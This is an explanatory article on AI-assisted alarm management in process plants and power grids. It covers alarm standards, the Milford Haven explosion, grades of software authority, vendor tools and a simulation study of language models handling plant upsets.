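# AI-assisted alarm management in industrial control systems: how suggestions are produced and how operators check them

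## Industrial alarms and the operator's task

An industrial control system measures and adjusts physical equipment such as distillation columns, pumps, power lines and water mains. Operators supervise it from screens and rely on alarms to learn that something has gone wrong in a part of the process they are not watching. AI-assisted alarm management adds software, much of it based on machine learning, that condenses the stream of alarms and measurements into a summary of which alarms belong together, what probably caused them, and what to do next. Software that can only present its output and cannot change the process is an advisory tool. How useful its advice can be depends a good deal on the underlying alarm system.

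### From sensor to screen

In a simple industrial process, a pump fills a tank with liquid. A level sensor sends its reading to a controller, a small computer that compares the reading with a target and moves a valve to hold the level there. In a refinery or chemical works, the controller usually belongs to a distributed control system (DCS), which covers a single plant. Power grids, pipelines and water networks use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers readings from equipment scattered over a wide area and sends commands back. In both cases, engineers also set an alarm limit, say at 85% of the tank's height. When the reading passes the limit, a line appears in the alarm list on the operator's screen, the tank's symbol changes colour and a horn usually sounds.

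A copy of the signal goes to the historian, the database that stores measurements, alarms and operator actions over time. The international standard IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), describes this path as a flow of data from measurement through alarm logic to the screen, with a log, a historian and performance statistics alongside. It also provides for external systems that use the alarm data. An advisory tool is normally one of these systems, and it gets all its information about the tank through the same sensors, limits and records.

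The safety instrumented system is separate from the control system, so a fault in the control system cannot disable it. If the level reaches 95%, a second sensor with its own logic stops the pump, whatever the controller or the operator does. This automatic shutdown, called a trip, is safe but expensive, and the sudden stop can disrupt neighbouring units. The alarm at 85% means that normal control has failed to hold the level, and the operator's job is to act before the level reaches the trip point.

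Engineers can calculate how long the operator has to respond. Suppose the level rises by one percentage point a minute and keeps rising for two minutes after someone closes the inlet. It takes ten minutes to rise from 85% to 95%. The process needs two of those minutes to react, so the operator has eight to notice the alarm, understand it and act. In IEC 62682, 85% is the alarm setpoint, 95% is the consequence threshold and the eight minutes are the allowable response time. If eight minutes is too short, the engineers can lower the setpoint, though this causes more alarms from harmless movements of the level, or they can automate the response.

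### What counts as an alarm

A control system generates many more signals than an operator ought to see. The International Society of Automation's standard, ISA-18.2, and its international counterpart define an alarm as an audible or visible signal of an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A pump starting on schedule does not qualify, because nothing abnormal has happened. A worn bearing that can wait for the maintenance crew on Monday is abnormal, but it requires no response from the operator. Signals like these are events, and they belong in a log or on someone else's list. If the operator would do nothing on seeing a proposed alarm, it should not be an alarm.

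The industry guide EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that own and run industrial plant, distinguishes alarms from other notifications in more detail. Its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), replaced the 2013 edition and treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms. The second edition of IEC 62682 dates from December 2022. In June 2026 ISA's notices still referred to the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, although the ISA committee responsible had begun a third revision. The two standards differ little because IEC adapted its first edition from the 2009 ISA text and included some of the 2016 changes in its second. Regulators refer to the same documents. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the European version of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice.

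Some alarms matter more than others. A plant's safety assessment may count the operator's response to a particular alarm as one of the layers that prevent an accident. Software that hides or delays such an alarm removes protection that the assessment relies on. Both IEC and EEMUA have a separate category, "highly managed alarms", for alarms that need stricter handling.

### Noticing, diagnosing, acting, confirming

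IEC models the operator's work as a feedback loop with three stages: detect, diagnose and respond. The operator detects the high level by hearing the horn, finding the new line in the list and acknowledging it, which silences the horn and marks the alarm as seen. An acknowledgement in the historian shows that somebody pressed a button, but not that they understood the problem.

Diagnosis takes longer. The outlet valve may have stuck, the pump may be delivering too much, or the sensor may be reading high while the tank level is normal. The operator opens a graph of the last hour, compares the flow into the tank with the flow out, and may radio a colleague in the field to check a gauge. Experience matters most at this stage, and AI tools are mainly meant to shorten it. The operator bases the response on the diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis can lead to a prompt but harmful response.

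Because the model is a loop, the operator's fourth step is to confirm that the action worked. The level should start to fall and the alarm should clear. If the level keeps rising, the diagnosis was wrong or the valve did not move. An alarm can also clear while the problem remains, for instance because the sensor has failed and now reads low, so a careful operator also checks a second measurement.

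An operator can manage these four steps for one alarm on one tank, but the work becomes difficult when a disturbance sets off dozens of alarms at once and each requires all four.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

On a Sunday morning in July 1994, an electrical storm upset several process units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, kept running while the units around it shut down. About five hours later there was an explosion. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, pumps had been feeding flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe at the flare drum failed and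 released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which ignited about 110 metres away. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

According to HSE's full investigation report of 1997, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can notice, diagnose, act and confirm at that rate, and operators in this position tend to acknowledge alarms to stop the noise.

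HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Its list of failures also includes poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The flood of alarms made it much harder for anyone to work out that the valve was shut, though it had not caused the valve to shut. Comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out of it could in principle have revealed the problem.

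### How much is too much

Plants count alarms per operator console because they are concerned with the limits of one person's attention. Commonly used benchmarks treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes (six an hour, roughly 150 a day) as acceptable, and about two every ten minutes as the most an operator can manage over long periods. An alarm flood begins at ten alarms in ten minutes, and many plants count it as over once the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The operators at Milford Haven received alarms at about twenty-five times the flood threshold.

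These numbers are rules of thumb. Ten alarms that all follow from one failed pump may be easier to handle than three unrelated ones. Daily averages also hide bursts, because 150 alarms in a quarter of an hour give the same daily figure as 150 spread over a day. IEC therefore lists average rate, peak rate and floods as separate measures. A plant can calculate them without special tools. In an engineering dissertation, Hills (2016) developed methods in standard software for comparing companies' alarm performance with the two standards and EEMUA 191.

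High alarm counts have a few recurring causes. A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly because the measurement hovers around the limit. The remedy is a deadband, a margin that the reading must cross before the alarm clears (on at 85%, off only below 83%), or a short delay before the alarm sounds. A standing alarm, which the standard calls stale, stays on for days or weeks, often because the equipment is out of use, and operators learn to ignore it. Consequential alarms are harder to deal with. When a pump trips, the flow downstream falls, then the pressure, then the level in the next vessel, while the level upstream rises and something overheats for lack of cooling. Each of these alarms is correct, but together they make the first one hard to find, and they account for most of a typical flood.

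One of the two established ways plants cope with alarms is to give each one a priority, which shows the operator which to handle first. Engineers should assign priorities according to how bad the consequence is and how little time there is to prevent it. A common target is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high priority. If half the alarms on a console have the top priority, the operator can't use it to choose among them. In an experiment, sound prioritisation reduced operators' errors.

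The other way is to remove alarms from view. In shelving, an operator hides an alarm for a limited time, and the system records this and later brings the alarm back. In designed suppression, the control logic hides alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has deliberately stopped. Both are legitimate if they are recorded. IEC sets requirements for shelving records and for taking alarms out of service, and expects the plant to monitor unauthorised suppression.

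### What ordinary engineering achieves

The number of alarms grew because they became easier to add. On the wall panels of older control rooms, each alarm needed a lamp, wiring and space, so a new one often had to replace an old one. In a DCS, an engineer adds an alarm by typing in a value. Installers set limits at 20% and 80% of a sensor's range out of habit, and mishaps and safety studies tended to lead to more alarms.

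In alarm rationalisation, a team, usually of operators and process and control engineers, reviews a plant's alarms one at a time. For each alarm, they ask what causes it, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long there is to do it. The team removes alarms that fail this review. For the rest, it sets a limit, a priority and a class, and writes down its reasons. The work is slow because a large plant has thousands of alarms, but it produces a written record of what each alarm is for.

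Simple repairs bring many gains sooner. Lloyd's Register, which inspects and classifies ships, applied IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191 to data from 11 vessels, covering more than 2,000 days and 40 million alarm-related events. According to MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026), fewer than half of the ships stayed below 30 alarms an hour, a lenient limit that is five times the average process plants aim for. On ships with unattended engine rooms, alarms disrupted 63% of rest periods. Some crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassed the circuits.

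Lloyd's Register calculated that dealing with the ten most frequent alarms could cut the total load by nearly 40%. In process plants, the usual target is for the ten most frequent alarms to make up no more than about 5% of the total. The 40% is an estimate, but it is consistent with a pilot on a working cruise ship, where the number of alarms fell by almost half in six months after engineers corrected valve installations, replaced faulty sensors and tuned existing systems, with no new technology. The pilot covered only one ship, and MarineLink mentions no comparison vessel. The report also gives up to 2,600 alarms a day on cruise ships and a peak of 4,691 in ten minutes. These figures cannot both describe the same day, so the first is presumably an average.

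*Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (Automation World, 2026) reports a larger reduction. Rompetrol Rafinare used DeltaV AgileOps, software from the automation supplier Emerson, to reduce nuisance alarms and bring its operations into line with EEMUA 191, and the number of DCS alarms fell by more than 95%. This is the supplier's figure, and such percentages depend heavily on the starting point. A console that goes from 20,000 alarms a day to 1,000 has improved by 95% but still receives about seven times the recommended number.

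Reducing the total number of alarms also does not guarantee that floods will stop. Repairing a chattering sensor removes thousands of alarms from quiet days but perhaps only a handful from the ten minutes after a pump trips. Most of the alarms left in those ten minutes are consequential alarms, each of which was judged worth keeping in the review. Designed suppression can remove some of them if engineers foresaw the situation. In situations they did not foresee, a tool that groups alarms and suggests a common cause can help in a way that repair and rationalisation cannot.

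### What a tool inherits

The same tool is a poor substitute for the repairs because its input, the alarm record, reflects the alarm system's faults. A model that learns which alarms tend to occur together will associate one chattering sensor with almost every other alarm. If the tool ranks alarms by priority and half of them are marked high, its ranking will be no better than the one operators already ignore. An alarm that a crew has bypassed leaves no entry, so a model trained on the record cannot tell whether the alarm was bypassed or the machine is healthy. Software also cannot retrieve the correct response to an alarm if no one wrote it down.

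False measurements are worse because the resulting advice can look coherent. At Milford Haven, the control system wrongly showed the outlet valve as open. A tool that relied on this signal would have searched elsewhere for the cause of the rising level and given two overloaded operators a plausible reason to do the same.

It therefore makes sense to fix the most frequent problem alarms first, then rationalise the rest, and only then add an AI tool. The order also affects the training data. A model trained on three years of alarms from before the clean-up has learned patterns from sensors that the plant has since replaced and limits that it has since changed. The plant needs new records, including some real upsets, before the model's suggestions will fit the current system.

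## Deciding whether the system advises or acts

Once a plant has a clean alarm record, it has to decide how much authority to give the software that reads it. Most suppliers of AI tools for control rooms sell tools that advise operators and leave control to them. But a few plants already let machine-learning software move valves, and in a 2026 simulation study, a language model controlled a chemical process during upsets. A plant can also give the software a level of authority between advice and full control, and can vary that level by alarm and action.

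### Seven grades of authority

The table lists the grades from least to most authority. Its example is the tank described earlier, whose level has passed the 85% alarm and will trip the pump at 95%.

| Grade | What the software does about the rising level | Who changes the process |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Reports that six alarms in two minutes concern the tank and its pump | Operator |
| Rank | Puts the high-level alarm at the top of the list | Operator |
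| Diagnose | Names a stuck outlet valve as the likely cause | Operator |
| Recommend | Suggests closing the inlet valve halfway | Operator, by entering the change |
| Act after approval | Prepares the command and sends it when the operator presses "yes" | Software, with a person's approval each time |
| Act within fixed bounds | Cuts the inlet flow by itself, by at most 10% at a time | Software, inside limits set by engineers |
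| Control freely | Chooses any valve movement it calculates to be best | Software |

The first four grades are advisory, the last two are autonomous control, and "act after approval" lies between them. Software at this middle grade can look almost the same on the screen as software that only makes recommendations, but it needs a connection that can send commands to the control system, so a software fault or an intruder could also cause commands to be sent.

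Tools in the low grades also carry risks. The grades measure authority over the process, but a tool with no authority can still strongly influence what the operator notices. If a summary omits an alarm, or a ranking pushes it onto the third page, the operator may never see it.

Other industries grade automation by what happens when it reaches its limits. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) compares these industries with chemical plants. A car counts as highly automated if it can bring itself to a safe condition without the driver, and driverless metros run where a train can safely stop. A chemical plant can trip when its control software meets a situation it cannot handle, but the shutdown loses production, and accidents are concentrated in the periods of shutting down and starting up again.

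### Products that advise

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant runs within Honeywell's own distributed control system. Honeywell (2026) announced the commercial launch on 19 March 2026, after pilots with partners that included Chevron and TotalEnergies. The tool both comments on alarms and forecasts them. Honeywell says that its predictions in the pilots came an average of five to ten minutes before the alarm would have sounded. For the tank, where the operator has eight minutes to respond after the alarm, a correct prediction would roughly double the time available.

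One of the pilots took place at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. Honeywell (2025) reported that the tool had forecast five potential events there, 12 minutes ahead on average. Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at the refinery, later gave a more mixed account in Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026). The model for drops in steam pressure gave 10 to 18 minutes' more warning than before, and operators acted on at least two of its alerts. A model for how the coke drums fill reached 75% accuracy, but the refinery dropped it because the decision to switch drums also depends on conditions outside the model. Guidance on responding to alarms covered more than 300 measurement points and was still under evaluation.

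Neither Honeywell's two announcements nor Klein's account gives a false-alarm rate. The lead times are hard to judge without one, because a model that warned of a steam failure every hour would also have predicted every real failure.

The alarm guidance belongs at the "recommend" grade, with an extra human step. According to Honeywell's product brochure *Experion Operations Assistant*, an expert or senior operator approves each analysis and recommendation before operators can see it. Chevron's experience shows why this review is sensible. Its engineers first applied machine learning alone to their alarm and operator records, which produced "a lot of hallucinations", according to Chevron's Amit Jain, quoted in Control Global's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge*. An action that followed an alarm was sometimes a response to something else in the plant, and the models could not distinguish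 such actions from responses to the alarm. The engineers added a map of how the equipment is connected, and people still review every recommended response before it reaches the console.

These reviewers have more time than an operator does during a plant upset. But they approve a response to a type of alarm without knowing what state the plant will be in when the alarm sounds, so the operator on shift still has to judge whether the approved response fits.

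Emerson's Ovation tools, for the power and water industries, span several grades. In July 2026, Emerson introduced five AI "agents" (Emerson, 2026). One ranks and summarises the alarms in an alarm flood, another correlates alarms and trips with live equipment data to find a root cause, and a third works out why a turbine start-up has stalled and recommends a correction. The agents run their analysis without a request from the operator, and Emerson's description of them as working autonomously in the background refers only to this analysis. Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* describes the AI as a layer beside the control loop that does not control the process directly.

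SEA-IT (SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool), a research tool for power grids, comes closer to acting. A slide in the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) shows an operator asking the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool replies with findings and yes-or-no questions, such as whether to restart a failed communication link, rerun a power-flow calculation, or redispatch generators because the grid's frequency is falling. Approving the calculation changes nothing on the grid, but approving the redispatch changes the output of power stations if the tool sends the instruction itself. The tool would then be acting after approval, whereas it only recommends if the operator must still enter the change. Similar questions on one screen can therefore give the tool very different authority, so a buyer needs to ask what each "yes" does.

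*eGridGPT*, a technical report on the language-model assistant underlying SEA-IT, also describes testing suggested actions on a physics-based simulation of the grid before recommending one. In June 2026, *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) described SEA-IT as federally funded and running on local computers, but gave no performance results. Water companies are at an earlier stage. A British project to find the root causes of alarms had finished its design by November 2026 but had not yet developed the tool, according to Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones*.

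### Software that already moves valves

Since 2022, machine-learning software has controlled two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators previously adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes because conventional control could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, and the control-system supplier Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually learns which actions score well. The software learned on a simulator built from plant data.

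Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report sponsored by Yokogawa, describes how the companies then gave the software more authority in steps. Engineers examined the software's behaviour and, when they could not explain it, sent the software back for more training. For six months the software recommended valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. After that it controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the software off. In its first long test, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification.

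Yokogawa (2023) announced the software's formal adoption in March 2023 and reported a 40% saving in steam compared with manual control. At a 2026 conference, an ENEOS manager said that the software had been in routine production for more than four years without model-related problems. All these figures come from the two companies. The 2023 announcement also stresses that the same model could remain in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. That claim bears on reliability, but it is hard to reconcile with Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, which describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown.

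In October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger project with Aramco, the Saudi oil company, in which several learned controllers directly run the unit that removes acid gases at the Fadhili gas plant. The partners again trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the existing safety functions. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that the unit uses 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less power. These savings are preliminary because the partners were still evaluating the system in detail at the time, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*.

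Yokogawa may since have made reinforcement-learning control a standard function of its CENTUM control system. It is included in the version released on 19 November 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026). The site publishes machine-written articles without prior human review, so this needs confirmation from Yokogawa.

Learned software can evidently act on a real plant, at least within bounds. But ENEOS chose a narrow, repetitive task with a clear objective and plenty of data. An alarm sounds when routine control has already failed, so success with two valves on ordinary days is weak evidence of how similar software would respond to an alarm.

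### Why plants usually start with advice

Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) asserts that taking control away from operators "introduces unnecessary risk". The post offers no data for this, but there are several arguments, of varying strength, for starting with a system that only advises.

The simplest safeguard is to give the software a read-only link to the control system, so that neither the software nor someone who breaks into it can send a wrong command. This protection is strongest when hardware enforces it, for example with a network device that passes data in only one direction, because anyone with the right password can change a software setting. The operator can still close the wrong valve on the software's advice, however. Software that can shelve alarms or change their priorities is not really read-only, since it alters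 what the operator sees.

Another argument against letting the system act is based on IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, which is meant to keep the trip system sufficiently independent of ordinary control. This is a strong reason to keep a learned model away from trip logic, trip settings and bypasses, but a much weaker reason to keep it away from ordinary valves. At Yokkaichi, the software moves valves while the interlocks stay in place as a separate safeguard. A tool that acts can still cause upsets that require the trip system to act more often, so the plant's safety assessment has to include the tool as a possible cause of upsets.

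The difficulty of proving a learned model safe matters more. Engineers can calculate when a conventional control loop will be stable, but they have no such proof for a language model, which, as Alhazmi points out, also has no guaranteed response time. Choi lists extreme cases missing from the AI's training among the obstacles to using it on the grid. Operating experience provides evidence of safety only slowly. If a system has run for *T* years without a failure, and failures occur at a constant rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 3/*T* a year. Four trouble-free years at Yokkaichi are therefore compatible with as many as 0.75 failures a year. Showing a rate below one failure in ten years would take 30 trouble-free years, with no important change to the model or the plant.

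Engineers can prove that limits on the software's actions are safe more easily than they can prove that its model is correct. If no permitted movement of the two valves can cause harm before the trip acts, they don't need to know why the software chose a particular movement. The lack of proof that the model is correct is therefore a strong objection to unrestricted control and a weaker one to action within narrow limits. It is also an objection to advice, because the recommendations are unproven too, and advice is safer only to the extent that operators catch the errors.

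Liability gives suppliers another reason to prefer systems that only advise. If an operator makes every change, the supplier can argue that the plant's staff were in control, which is harder if the supplier's own software moved the valve. The legal position depends on the country and the contract. Liability may explain much of suppliers' caution about letting software act, but shifting responsibility to operators does not make the plant safer. It can also leave them with the blame for approving a recommendation that they had neither the time nor the means to check.

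Operators also need time to get used to such a tool. During the 35-day test at Yokkaichi, staff phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the software because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. An advisory period lets operators see such moves while they still make the changes themselves. If the plant records which suggestions operators rejected and whether they were right to, this period can also produce the best available evidence on whether to give the tool more authority. ENEOS and Yokogawa have published no such figures for their six months, so an outsider cannot tell whether the recommendations were good or operators had stopped questioning them.

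Finally, a plant can easily withdraw an advisory tool because operators go back to working without it, but operators at Yokkaichi can also switch off the software that acts. Nobody can reverse the physical result of a bad action, such as liquid in a flare line, so advice has an advantage if the operator stops the action in time. Both kinds of tool become harder to withdraw the longer they are used, because operators who have not adjusted a valve by hand for four years are out of practice, and so are operators who have left diagnosis to a screen. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983, observing that automation takes over the tasks that engineers can specify and leaves people with the abnormal situations.

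### Alarms that a tool should leave alone

For some alarms even advice needs special care. When engineers assess the risk of an accident, they often estimate how frequently something starts the dangerous sequence and multiply this by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose the tank's level control fails once in ten years, the operator fails to respond correctly to the high-level alarm one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows at a rate of

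0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year,

or once in 10,000 years. The alarm and the operator's response together form a protection layer, and the calculation credits them with a tenfold reduction in risk. One in ten is a common assumption for this layer. It depends on an alarm that works independently of the original failure, a defined response, a trained operator and enough time.

If a tool hides the alarm, the operator's failure rate rises from 10% to 100%, and the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. If bad advice raises the failure rate from 10% to 30%, the risk triples. Plant staff could easily miss either change for a long time, because the level control fails only about once a decade.

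A tool should therefore never hide, delay, regroup or downgrade an alarm that the safety assessment credits as a protection layer. The alarm should appear in its usual place, with the response that engineers wrote for it, even when the AI tool has crashed. Adding a diagnosis beside the alarm is less dangerous, but reading it takes up part of the operator's eight minutes, and a wrong diagnosis can distract from the written response. It is safer to show no AI advice on these alarms until the plant has tested in a simulator how the advice affects operators.

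The plant also should not count the advice as an additional protection layer. Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently, and the advice depends on the same operator who responds to the alarm and usually on the same sensors as the other safeguards. A level sensor that reads too low can cause errors in both the controller and the AI tool, and in the alarm if it uses the same reading.

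The same restrictions make sense for fire and gas alarms, "highly managed" alarms, and alarms that leave the operator only enough time to carry out a practised action. Alarms that report failed sensors or lost communications also need to stay visible, because they warn the operator that the tool may be using false data.

### A language model in charge of a simulated plant

Alhazmi, who works for the Saudi chemical company SABIC, presents the strongest case so far for letting software act during a process upset. He tested large reasoning models (language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation based on a real chemical process. The models had no training for the task. The simulated plant has a reactor, a separator, a stripper and 41 measurements.

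Alhazmi compared each model with two conventional arrangements. The first was basic control, which keeps the plant steady under normal conditions. The second was a reference controller with two extra functions designed by experts, one that corrects the mix of raw materials and one that cuts production when the plant approaches a limit. Basic control had these functions switched off, but the language model could switch them on.

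Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise each time, which made 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours. Five scenarios had a disturbance that basic control could handle alone. Another five always ended in a trip under basic control, and the remaining three required a change in product grade that basic control could not follow. Trips and orderly shutdowns both counted as failures.

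The software called the model when an alarm sounded and also every two hours, up to 12 times per episode. Each time, the model received a summary of the active alarms, the trends, the distance to each limit and the time left before reaching it, and any measurements that contradicted one another. It returned one of twelve listed diagnoses and one action. It could change one of nine setpoints, switch on one of two extra functions, start one of four prepared procedures such as a 25% production cut, do nothing, or shut the plant down. It could not move a valve directly. This arrangement fits the grade "act within fixed bounds".

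An automatic check examined each proposal before it took effect. One part compared the action with fixed limits on its size and frequency. For setpoint changes and the two extra functions, another part simulated the next six hours with and without the action, and blocked it if it was likely to make matters worse. The model could revise a rejected proposal once. It could also use the same simulator to try out an action before proposing it. The simulator's inputs did not identify the disturbance that had struck the plant.

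| Arrangement | Episodes within limits, of 39 | Proposals rejected for breaking fixed limits | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | – | – |
| Reference controller | 39 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 3 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 10 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 27 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 13 | $0.07 |

All four model configurations did far better than basic control, and none differed reliably from the reference controller. Even with a perfect score over 39 episodes, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 7% if the episodes were independent. But they came from only 13 scenarios, and counting each scenario once raises the limit to about 21%.

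Alhazmi then removed the automatic check from the best-documented configuration, Sonnet-5 at high effort, and the plant again stayed within limits in all 39 episodes. He concludes that the good decisions came from the model, and he regards the check as an independent layer of protection. The first conclusion follows for Sonnet-5, but he did not repeat the test with GLM-5.2, which broke the fixed limits nine times as often. The check's independence is doubtful because it and the model relied on the same simulator and measurements, so one error could make both wrong. The check also failed to prevent the three trips in the 156 episodes run by the models. In one, GLM-5.2 reacted to a disturbance that would have settled by itself, and it drained a vessel through a series of individually acceptable steps until the plant tripped.

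Across the four configurations, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no action. In the simulation, 41 of these interventions did no serious harm, but on a real plant each one would still disturb production and give the operators something to investigate. The main model was also cautious enough to be expensive, running one raw-material feed about 19% below the reference controller's level in the scenarios that tripped basic control.

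Alhazmi also tested a simple script, a fixed table of rules such as cutting production when the pressure becomes critical, and gave it the same summary, actions and check as the language model. The script kept the plant within limits as well as the language model did, so on this benchmark it was enough to switch on functions that experts had already designed. But the script's diagnosis was correct in only 2 of the 15 episodes that tripped basic control, while Sonnet-5 at high effort was correct in all 15. The scoring was generous because a diagnosis counted if it was right on any call in an episode, and the models' final diagnoses were less accurate. Even so, the language model's clearest advantage was in diagnosis, which an advisory tool can offer without any authority to act.

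The model's performance depended heavily on what the summary included. At first, the summary listed the desired product grade beside the measured one but not the difference between them. The model corrected the grade in only six of nine episodes, and in the other three the product ended up 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the model corrected the grade in all nine. An advisory tool would have the same weakness, and an operator who saw only its summary might also miss the gap between the two grades.

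The study did not use a real plant or compare the models with human operators. Alhazmi added no false sensor readings or faulty valve signals, so the benchmark does not test how the models would handle a fault like the misreported valve at Milford Haven. It also contains no upsets that the prepared functions and procedures do not cover, and those are the upsets in which an experienced operator would be most useful.

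### Whether unchecked advice amounts to control

An advisory tool effectively controls the plant if operators accept every suggestion without checking it. Suppose 5% of a tool's suggestions are wrong. If operators catch four out of five of these, one suggestion in a hundred leads to a wrong action. If they catch none, five in a hundred do, the same as if the software had acted alone. Unchecked advice can be more dangerous than bounded control, because a tool that writes free text can recommend anything, whereas the model in Alhazmi's study could take only a short list of actions within fixed limits.

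The operator can always refuse, as suppliers can point out, but this protects the plant only if operators have a reason to refuse at the right moment. The phone calls at Yokkaichi show that operators do sometimes want to intervene, but people often follow wrong automated advice when nothing prompts them to look further.

Having experts approve suggestions in advance, as at Chevron and Port Arthur, is a better answer. This removes suggestions that would never be sensible, though it can't show that an approved one suits the present situation. A plant can also restrict recommendations to the actions it would allow an autonomous system to take, and test them against the same limits. Such an automatic check reduces the damage that unchecked advice can do, but it does not replace the operator's judgement.

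The objection fails if operators actually check the suggestions, and whether they can depends largely on how much time and evidence they have. When the tool suggests that the tank's outlet valve has stuck, an operator with eight minutes can check this against other evidence. During an alarm flood like the one at Milford Haven, operators cannot do this for each suggestion, so a "yes" button would only make them appear to be in control.

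A plant can set the level of automation for each action according to what the operator could check and how quickly. If the operator has time and a second measurement to check against, it is reasonable for the system to recommend the action. If the response is needed before anyone could check it, the plant does better to automate it with conventional logic that engineers can test in advance.

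## Grouping alarms, finding causes and choosing a response with statistical models

An advisory tool has to work out which alarms belong together, what caused them and which response would help the operator. Engineers used statistical models for this long before language models existed, and most of the steps can be inspected. Each step uses the output of the one before, so a mistake in cleaning the alarm log can lead the tool to display a wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

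### Cleaning the log and cutting it into floods

A raw log contains much more than alarms. Kelly (2024), in *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3*, describes a prototype for the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the country's largest power grid. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, developed it with AEMO and RMIT University for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Two months of AEMO's data from 2023 held 8.8 million alarm records, about 100 a minute. Most were notices about computer systems and communications rather than the grid. The team applied the same filters AEMO uses in its control room, so the software worked on the alarms that operators saw.

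Chattering alarms must be removed next, because they make unrelated floods look alike. At a Canadian oil plant described in *Advanced Alarm Monitoring Based on Alarm Data* (Hu, 2016), one alarm came on 653 times in 67 hours. A 20-second delay timer, which filters out rapid switching, cut this to 391. *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020), which used the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, also removed repeats of the same alarm within a flood. This makes floods easier to compare, but it can delete the main symptom of a valve that keeps sticking and freeing itself.

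Errors in the time stamps are harder to see. AEMO's SCADA system records alarms to the second, but its list of planned outages is accurate only to the minute. The databases also did not share a consistent time reference, so the team had to align them by hand. If the clock in a compressor's controller is 30 seconds behind, all the compressor's alarms are stamped 30 seconds too early, and the compressor may look like the source of a fault that began elsewhere.

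The software then identifies alarm floods in the cleaned log. *Development of Data-Driven Methods for Alarm Flood Monitoring and Analysis* (Parvez, 2023) uses the common threshold of ten alarms in ten minutes. When a sliding window reaches that number, the software treats all the alarms in the window as the start of a flood and adds each new alarm as it arrives. If a pump set off a single alarm an hour earlier, the window leaves it out, even though it may be the most informative alarm. The software also groups alarms from two unrelated faults into one flood if the faults happen together.

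Some serious incidents cause no alarm flood, so a tool that starts only after ten alarms could miss them. On 8 June 2023, for example, AEMO's operators logged a "non-credible contingency", a failure too unlikely for them to guard against routinely, but the number of alarms did not rise much.

A cleaning error usually leaves an alarm out of the tool's groups. The alarm still appears in the ordinary alarm list, but an operator who looks only at the groups won't notice that it is missing. A count of discarded alarms, with a link to the list, at least makes the omission visible.

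### Matching a flood to earlier ones

When a fault recurs, it tends to set off many of the same alarms in a similar order. If engineers recorded the cause of an earlier alarm flood, the tool can suggest that cause. But two floods from the same fault are rarely identical. In the Tennessee Eastman study, random noise changed the alarms across 60 simulations of the same fault, although a common pattern remained visible.

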